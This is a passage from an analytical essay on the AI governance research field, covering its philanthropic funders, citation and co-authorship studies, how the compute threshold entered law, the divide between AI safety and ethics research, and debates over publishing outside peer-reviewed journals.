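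| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | A large stake in OpenAI |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | Donors it advises |
| Astralis Foundation | not given | $100 million | Over a dozen donors, none of them AI companies |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | Jaan Tallinn and, since 2026, Moskovitz |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45 million | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others |

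Coefficient provided about 70% of the 2025 total on Manifund's full list and should provide a little over half of the 2026 total. The field depends more on a few people than it appears from the list, because Moskovitz is paying for $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round and Tallinn for $34 million, and both men also back Lightcone Commons. Older foundations give far less. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* records two grants, totaling $450,000, for meetings of leading scientists on AI risk.

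According to *A genealogy of AI safety*, governments began to outspend philanthropy around 2023. It lists $159 million for the British institute, $74 million for the British research agency ARIA, $36.5 million from Canada and about $20 million each from Australia and the US National Science Foundation. The claim is doubtful because the post counts only grants it could itemise. These total about $335 million from all funders from 2024 to mid-2026, while Coefficient says it alone committed $519 million in 2024 and 2025.

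Universities mostly appear in these records as recipients. *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* lists 37 grants that Open Philanthropy made at least partly for AI governance up to late 2020, and estimates that 22 of them were almost entirely for that purpose. They include grants to Yale in 2017 and Oxford in 2018 for the work of Dafoe, one of the field's founders, and one to GovAI in 2020. Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, has supported Dafoe since before he published his research agenda.

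Much more money may be coming from AI companies. Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that the seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at that valuation. The company also plans to put 5% of its shares, about $75 billion, into a public benefit fund. Nobody knows how much of this will go to AI governance, since charities for global health and animal welfare also hope for a share.

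### Whose safety research do people cite?

For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI that five companies and six American universities produced between January 2020 and March 2025. With the help of an AI model, they classified 1,178 of these as research on safety and reliability. They divided credit for joint papers by each institution's share of the authors.

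On this measure, the companies wrote 30% of the generative AI papers but received 60% of the citations. In safety and reliability, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations than any of the six universities.

Despite the title, most of this is technical work, because Strauss and colleagues count any research on making models safer or more reliable as governance research. The companies' lead comes mainly from papers on alignment and testing. A keyword search for disclosure, audits and standards, the topics closest to governance as defined here, found the equivalent of 22 papers, 15 from the universities and seven from the companies. The sample also leaves out Oxford, Cambridge and every think tank. The study provides good evidence that companies lead technical safety research, but little evidence about who leads policy research.

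The technical lead still matters for policy, because regulators need technical results to write and enforce rules. Strauss and colleagues found that only 4% of company papers dealt with risks that arise in use, such as medical errors, misinformation and persuasion. They blame commercial incentives and an "ideology" of existential risk. But only 6% of university papers dealt with these risks, so company incentives can't be the whole explanation. Academics also lack data on how people use the models, because companies rarely share it.

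Companies also control what their researchers publish. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a former OpenAI employee said that policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers for unflattering implications. Researchers then avoided projects they did not expect to pass the review. A count of published papers leaves out any work that was never started for this reason.

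### Do shared funders and friends narrow the questions?

Ahmed and colleagues, discussed in Wang's *Contesting AI Safety* (2024), argue that people interested in existential risk, AI safety and effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources) now form a single "epistemic community", with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. Web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions hold it together. A student might discover AI risk on a forum, follow the community's career advice into a company, and later judge new research by what people on the same forum think of it.

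The personal ties can be close. Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, founded the research centre where the evaluator METR began. He is now head of safety at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and Transformer notes that he is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient. The article discloses that Coefficient is also Transformer's main funder, so Coefficient's money has not prevented this criticism.

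Coefficient's approach has become more directive. In 2020 the funder, then called Open Philanthropy, wrote that it did not know whether tighter regulation would reduce or increase catastrophic risk, and it funded research to find out. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, its recruitment post from May 2026, describes choosing a gap to fill, recruiting a founder and helping to start the organisation. The examples include a scorecard for AI companies, specialised auditors and technology for verifying agreements. This approach may make it harder for critics of audits to get funding for research into their objections.

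Defenders of the community reply that speed matters. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluator Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper. Few other funders were interested in the early years, so without these donors there might have been less research. Open Philanthropy said it would fund useful work whether or not the researchers shared its concerns. People in the community disagree about policy, with proposals ranging from disclosure rules to a halt lasting decades. Most agree that the danger is serious, and critics want that belief tested more than any other.

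A funder can change what researchers think, or it can choose researchers who already agree with it. Either can narrow a field, and the published papers may look the same in both cases. Comparing applicants who just won a grant with those who just missed one would help distinguish influence from selection. If only the winners moved towards the funder's views, that would be evidence of influence. Outsiders would struggle to do this study because they can't see the rejected applications, and Manifund notes that even the $160 million grant is missing from Coefficient's public database.

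### Does the agenda serve the leading companies?

Wang argues that terms such as "catastrophic risk" and "cold war" mainly serve particular commercial and political interests and shut down a broader debate about safety. One version of this criticism is that strict rules keep out smaller competitors. *Frontier AI Regulation* accepted this risk, and some of its authors worked at companies that could benefit from such rules.

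The donors have interests in the industry too. Forbes India's *Change agents* reports that Moskovitz and Tuna gave $30 million to OpenAI's nonprofit in 2017, and that Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021. That stake was worth an estimated $500 million by mid-November 2025. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that the wealth of both Moskovitz and Tallinn depends heavily on AI.

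Moskovitz and Tuna moved the Anthropic stake into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025, so that any large return would go to philanthropy. In October 2026 Coefficient Giving said it would donate any equity from its own investments in AI companies to the Against Malaria Foundation. These steps leave less room for personal profit, but if returns from Anthropic pay for future grants, the donors' giving still depends partly on the company's success.

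The policies fit the charge only partly. The heaviest duties in the state laws apply to developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue, which spares small competitors. Tallinn's funding priorities include speed limits, liability laws and off-switches, which could cost the leading companies a great deal. The companies support different sides. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* reports that Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards, while Build American AI promotes the industry-friendly federal rules that OpenAI prefers. The charge is more plausible for licences, which limit who may build AI, than for disclosure duties.

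### How research reaches officials

Open Philanthropy's example of success comes from nuclear policy. In 1991 the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a study by Ash Carter and others of the Soviet Union's nuclear weapons. Carter briefed Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, and then helped their staff draft a law to secure and dismantle the weapons. Nunn said the study had an "astounding effect". By 2013 the programme set up under the law had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads.

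Yet Carter later wrote that the two senators and their staff were already working on a similar scheme. The report may have improved the bill or won over other senators without being the reason the bill existed. To measure the report's influence, a historian would need to know what the senators planned before the briefing and what they changed afterwards. Measuring the influence of AI policy research requires the same comparison.

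Researchers can bring their ideas into government by taking jobs there, as Christiano did, and fellowships prepare others to do the same. Coefficient Giving says that former participants in MATS, a training programme it funds, make up a meaningful part of the safety staff at some government institutes. These moves show that people from the field have access to decisions, but not that they have changed any decisions.

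The influence of commissioned advice is easier to trace. The Irish Times' *‘You should freak out’* reports that the European Commission hired METR, Epoch AI and a testing company, EquiStamp, to help its regulators watch for loss of control over AI. The three organisations are building tools for judging the risk from powerful models, which could affect how the Commission enforces the AI Act. But the Commission must already have taken the danger seriously to order the work. Epoch AI is also due to receive $68 million from Coefficient over three years, so a regulator that hires several advisers may still hear from people with the same funder.

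Some researchers help draft policy. GovAI and LawAI had named roles in writing the EU's code of practice, and Astralis funds LawAI's EU team. Comparing the researchers' comments with successive drafts would show which of their proposed changes were kept.

### How the compute threshold became law

Governments adopted the compute threshold after researchers had discussed it. This sequence suggests that the research influenced policy, but the record lacks the most important evidence needed to confirm it.

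| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| September 2022: Open Philanthropy funds a GovAI workshop on compute governance | Documented in a copy of the funder's records |
| The workshop shapes later proposals for thresholds | Inferred |
| July 2023: *Frontier AI Regulation* mentions 10^26 operations as a possible threshold | Documented |
| October 2023: President Biden's order requires reports above 10^26 | Documented |
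| Officials take the figure from the paper | Inferred |
| 2024: the EU's AI Act becomes law with a threshold of 10^25 | Documented |
| 2025: California and New York use 10^26 | Documented |
| The states take the figure from Biden's order | Inferred |

Longterm Wiki's *Centre for the Governance of AI* lists the workshop grant as $50,532, and Longterm Wiki's *Child of Coefficient Giving* (2026) gives its date. The wiki marks the first record as failing its source check, so this step is less certain than the others.

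The paper and Biden's order, three months apart, used the same figure, so the paper may have influenced the order. But 10^26 is a round number that even Meta's largest model of 2024 did not reach, so officials who wanted to cover only future models could have chosen it themselves. The EU chose a figure ten times lower, which shows that governments did not all copy one proposal. Heim and Koessler's detailed defence of thresholds appeared in 2024, too late to have inspired the order. Early drafts of the order, or interviews with the officials who wrote it, could settle the question.

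### When research mattered less

Adopted proposals can also be short-lived. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which ended the federal reporting threshold. Legislators in California and New York dropped mandatory audits despite strong support from experts, and SB 53 does not require the outside testing that Governor Newsom's own panel recommended.

Washington has been even less predictable. In *The Flood*, Leicht counts only a handful of AI safety advocacy groups there and describes American policy in mid-2026 as an erratic licensing regime run by executive order. Two decisions came soon after shocks. The government stopped Anthropic's Fable 5 after reports of a specific security weakness, and the United States and China agreed on an incident channel about two months after the Hugging Face breach.

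Research may still affect what governments do after a shock, because officials in a hurry need a plan. LawAI's *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* proposes licensing frontier AI under existing legal powers until Congress acts, and the Commerce Department used existing export controls against Fable 5. The resemblance does not show that anyone in the department had read the proposal. The framework for testing models before release is secret, so outsiders can't check whether its designers used the research.

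## How far has it entered academic social science?

So far, individual scholars have taken up research on preventing an AI catastrophe faster than departments have. If this research were part of a university discipline, journal editors and colleagues who study other subjects would read it, and few of them would have ties to its main donors.

### Journals, handbooks and posts

Economists have published some of this work in leading journals. Jones's model of growth and existential risk and Acemoglu and Lensman's model of adopting a risky technology both appeared in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024. Jones and Acemoglu were already prominent and did not come from the field's early centres, so they had little to gain from making the field look respectable.

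The subject has entered political science mainly through international relations. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager published their race model in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, and Ding published his study of nuclear safety cooperation in the *European Journal of International Relations*. Trager and Ding have both worked with GovAI, so these articles show that AI governance researchers can satisfy outside reviewers. They are weaker evidence that other political scientists have become interested.

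*The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a research agenda by the political scientist Jonas Tallberg and colleagues, is better evidence of that. Its empirical half would map the international rules on AI and explain how they came about. Its normative half, modelled on earlier research on democracy and justice in global governance, would examine which ideals those rules should meet and how well they meet them. In his 2018 agenda, Dafoe began with catastrophic risks and asked which institutions could reduce them, but a political scientist could carry out much of the newer agenda without any opinion on whether AI might cause a catastrophe. AI governance could therefore become a normal topic in political science while research on catastrophe stayed outside the discipline.

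Two of Tallberg's co-authors, Markus Furendal and Magnus Lundgren, edited the *Handbook on the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* for the academic publisher Edward Elgar. Hatz wrote the review of nuclear analogies as a chapter for this book, which was in press in August 2025. Oxford University Press publishes the *Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, which includes a chapter by Dafoe. A handbook shows that a publisher expects enough readers to buy a survey of the subject. A handbook chapter is weaker evidence of quality than a journal article, because editors usually invite the chapters.

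Law is harder to judge in this way. Law reviews have published work on licensing AI, including the article by Guha and colleagues, but students edit most American law reviews and choose the articles. An article may therefore be carefully edited without any specialist having judged whether its argument is sound.

These examples show that good journals will accept such work, but not how often they do. In mid-2024, Jehn and colleagues still found papers on AI governance scattered among other topics.

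University posts are similarly hard to interpret, because a department that employs someone who writes about AI has not necessarily created a post for the subject. Hatz, for example, works in the Department of Peace and Conflict Research at Uppsala University, and a scholar of war can take up AI for a few years and then drop it. A permanent post in AI governance would be a stronger sign that the subject has entered academic social science, because the university would probably look for a successor in the same field. Doctoral places are also a better sign than the fellowships that train most newcomers, since a three-month fellowship is too short to learn a discipline's methods.

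### Conferences, and the divide between safety and ethics

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) found no peer-reviewed conference exclusively for AI safety when they compared research on safety with research on AI ethics in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*. For ethics, they used all 1,770 papers from the field's two main conferences since 2018, 833 from AIES and 937 from FAccT. For safety, they had no equivalent source, so they started with 383 papers from an earlier survey and added 1,397 from the websites of 35 organisations and from individual researchers, for a total of 1,780.

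The two totals are almost equal, but they do not show the relative size of the fields, because the safety total depends on which organisations the researchers chose. The safety papers are mostly technical, although the organisations include GovAI and RAND. The ethics total excludes papers in law and philosophy journals.

A newer conference, which safety researchers share with ethics researchers, partly fills the gap. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) held its first meeting in Paris in February 2025, by invitation only, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)*. The press of AAAI, a long-established association of AI researchers, publishes the papers from the second meeting. IASEAI's proceedings site lists 58 items, including papers from July 2026 on subjects as different as privacy in language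 models and which tasks people would like robots to do.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh distinguish four ways in which the two groups deal with their differences. In "radical confrontation", each group tries to discredit the other. In "disengagement", researchers avoid the dispute and continue their own work. In "compartmentalized coexistence", both groups attend the same meetings but sit on separate panels and never discuss where they disagree. In "critical bridging", which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh prefer, the groups set out their disagreements and then look for problems they both want to solve.

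Inadequate governance is one such problem, and papers in both fields discuss the lack of international coordination, conflicts between jurisdictions and missing standards. Ethics researchers mostly want governance to establish who is liable for harm and hold them to account, while safety researchers more often want it to make systems technically reliable. So the two groups could agree that the rules are inadequate but disagree about what a better law should require. The evidence is fairly weak, since one of the study's two researchers assigned all the topics after reading only titles and abstracts.

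Co-authorship shows a sharper separation between safety and ethics research. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) identified 6,442 papers on safety or ethics at 12 computer science conferences between 2020 and 2025, and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one of the two fields. If researchers in two fields of equal size chose collaborators at random, the figure would be about 50%.

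Roytburg and Miller also stress that very few people connect the fields. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. But the figure was still 86.4% when they shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random, so the concentration mostly reflects how AI researchers collaborate in general. The divide also has many exceptions, since 51% of the researchers with at least two papers in the sample had used the vocabulary of both fields.

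In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) argues that the divide affects whose suffering counts as a catastrophe. Silva used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences by topic. Safety research grew from 0.5% of the papers in 2020 (about 35) to 6.4% in 2025 (about 1,290), overtaking ethics research. Only eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, and none makes it a central subject.

The growth is striking, but the result on race follows partly from the method, because each paper could belong to only one category and the definition of ethics included discrimination. A paper about racial harm would almost always count as ethics. Definitions make a large difference. Only 27.3% of the papers that Roytburg and Miller classed as safety met the stricter definition in Silva.

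Both studies cover technical conferences, so they don't measure how divided governance researchers are. The company safety frameworks provide some evidence closer to policy. Silva points out that most of them, except NVIDIA's and Cohere's, set no threshold for discrimination. A hospital algorithm that gives thousands of Black patients too little care might never cause a single event large enough to count as a catastrophe under the usual thresholds. Supporters of those thresholds can reply that discrimination law already covers such cases, while few laws covered catastrophic risk until recently. This division of labour is reasonable only if governments enforce both kinds of law.

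### Do governance researchers study people?

One sign of how far the field has adopted the methods of social science is its use of surveys, interviews and experiments. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) asked researchers in AI safety and ethics about such work, which they define as collecting data directly from people. They surveyed 93 researchers, 25 of them mainly in governance, and interviewed 17, four of them in governance.

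In every group, researchers valued such studies more than they practised them. The governance researchers did significantly less of this work, and wanted to do less of it, than the "sociotechnical" researchers, who study AI together with the people and institutions around it. The governance researchers used qualitative methods more than the technical researchers did, but on most measures these two groups did not differ significantly. Many people who study AI governance apparently do not work as empirical social scientists, which is less surprising in a field that includes lawyers and policy analysts.

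Bo and colleagues also asked respondents to rate how much various barriers had affected their research with human subjects, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (a great deal).

| Barrier | Governance | Technical | All respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of time | 3.1 | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| Lack of funding | 2.6 | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| Lack of collaborators | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Uncertainty about methods | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
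| Lack of participants | 1.6 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Effect on career | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

The groups differed in their uncertainty about methods, on which the sociotechnical researchers averaged only 0.9. They did not differ significantly on time, funding or participants. Training in the methods, which social science departments already teach, could reduce that uncertainty.

The interviews help explain the other barriers. A governance researcher said that fieldwork depends on building partnerships, and that a smaller study can take ten times as long. A nonprofit manager funded student fellowships at universities, partly because nonprofits often have no ethics board to approve research on people. Some students in other areas had supervisors who opposed such studies. A technical researcher had to abandon an experiment because it would have cost $300,000, while another interviewee said a computational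 paper cost under $1,000.

The nonprofit manager also told Bo and colleagues that "the studies we need for AI policy are non-existent yet". That overstates the gap, because Hoes and Gilardi's experiments tested a claim that matters in policy debates, and several surveys have measured what rules the public wants. But those studies measure opinions, and there is much less evidence on how people behave under a particular rule, such as whether auditors find the faults they are supposed to find.

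The sample limits what these results can show. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly from people who had attended IASEAI's 2026 conference. The interviewees had volunteered, so they probably already liked research on human subjects. The 25 governance researchers may not resemble political scientists or economists who write about AI but go to their own disciplines' conferences. One governance interviewee thought even IASEAI leaned towards safety because the safety groups "have money and presence".

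### Are social scientists losing ground in AI research?

Social scientists can also influence AI research by joining technical teams. *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary* (Markus, Gilardi and Stetsenko, 2025) examines about 102,000 technical AI papers from 2014 to 2024 on a large preprint server. The researchers trained software to find sentences about ethical values or social problems, and inferred each author's discipline from their earlier publications.

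Teams that included social scientists or humanities scholars, but no natural scientists, paid the most attention to societal concerns. On average, 20.9% of the sentences examined in their papers were about these concerns, compared with 7.8% for teams made up only of computer scientists. But the first group's share of all sentences about societal concerns fell from 25.7% in 2014 to 3.8% in 2024, while the computer scientists' share rose from 49.0% to 71.2%.

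Although their share fell, these mixed teams wrote more such sentences in 2024 than in 2014 if the total number grew more than about sevenfold over the decade. Some social scientists who use computational methods may also count as computer scientists because of where they have published. More importantly for this field, the sample excludes social science journals by design. Markus and colleagues therefore show that computer scientists increasingly discuss social problems without help from other disciplines, but not that social scientists have stopped studying AI.

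One might expect political scientists and AI researchers to work together on foreign policy. Pozniak and Sania (2026), in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, searched the titles and abstracts of 79,954 papers for tests of how AI systems perform in diplomacy, crises or war, and found 12. Five deal with realistic tasks, such as how language models behave in war games, and seven use strategy games such as *Diplomacy* and *Civilization*.

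Most of the 79,954 papers had no reason to mention foreign policy, so the tiny percentage means little. A more useful comparison is with the 413 papers that the search found in nearby areas, such as cyber operations and negotiation. Pozniak and Sania checked 500 of the papers their keywords had excluded and found no mistakes, but the search may still have missed some relevant papers. If those 500 were a random sample, an error rate of up to about 0.6% would still be plausible, which could mean several hundred of the more than 78,000 excluded papers. Governments may also run secret tests. The study covers technical tests of AI used in foreign policy, so it is weak evidence of how many political scientists study treaties or export controls on AI.

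### The case for working outside journals

Speed is the best reason for a governance researcher to avoid journals. *Frontier AI Regulation* appeared three months before President Biden's order on AI; a year of journal review would have delayed it until nine months after. Avoiding journals also makes it easier to write with AI company employees, who know how developers train and test models but may have little reason to spend a year answering reviewers.

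Peer review can also be poor. According to Transformer, so many overworked reviewers in machine learning have given papers to ChatGPT that a major conference condemned the practice. The articles on existential risk that Bareis and colleagues criticised had all passed peer review.

Informal criticism sometimes works well, as it did when the Forecasting Research Institute revised its early survey result. But it depends on who reads the work, and readers of the same forum may share the author's assumptions. A journal can choose a reviewer from outside the forum, who might catch problems like the apparent mismatch of units in Jones's draft on safety spending.

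Technical AI safety shows how a closed circle of researchers can miss what others already know. In 2023 the machine learning professor David Krueger listed reasons that safety researchers outside universities had given him for not publishing in academic venues, including that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. The publication Transformer reports that academics who study language models have complained that newcomers rediscover existing methods. Other researchers have compared studies of "scheming" AI with the ape language research of 50 years ago, in which scientists who hoped to find language were too quick to see it. Governance researchers may be less isolated, since technical researchers reported significantly less collaboration across disciplines than any other group in Bo and colleagues' survey. But governance researchers could still make similar mistakes with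 ideas from law or international relations that specialists tested long ago.

Safety researchers may also have lost some of the trust the public places in scientists when they left academic institutions. Transformer suggests this, citing a Pew survey in which a large majority of Americans were confident that scientists act in the public interest. Trust may matter even more in governance, because the proposals would restrict powerful companies. A bill's opponents can more easily dismiss a report from a think tank whose main donor fears AI than the same finding published in a peer-reviewed journal by an economist with no connection to that donor.

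Researchers can often share a paper quickly and still have it peer reviewed. The race model by Armstrong and colleagues and Jones's growth model both circulated as papers before journals published them. Journal publication takes time and may bring little reward to someone at a think tank, especially once the policy debate has moved on. It is hardly worth the effort for comments on a draft bill, which are of little use after the vote. For a model, survey or historical case that people will cite for years, getting the result right matters much more than avoiding a delay of some months.
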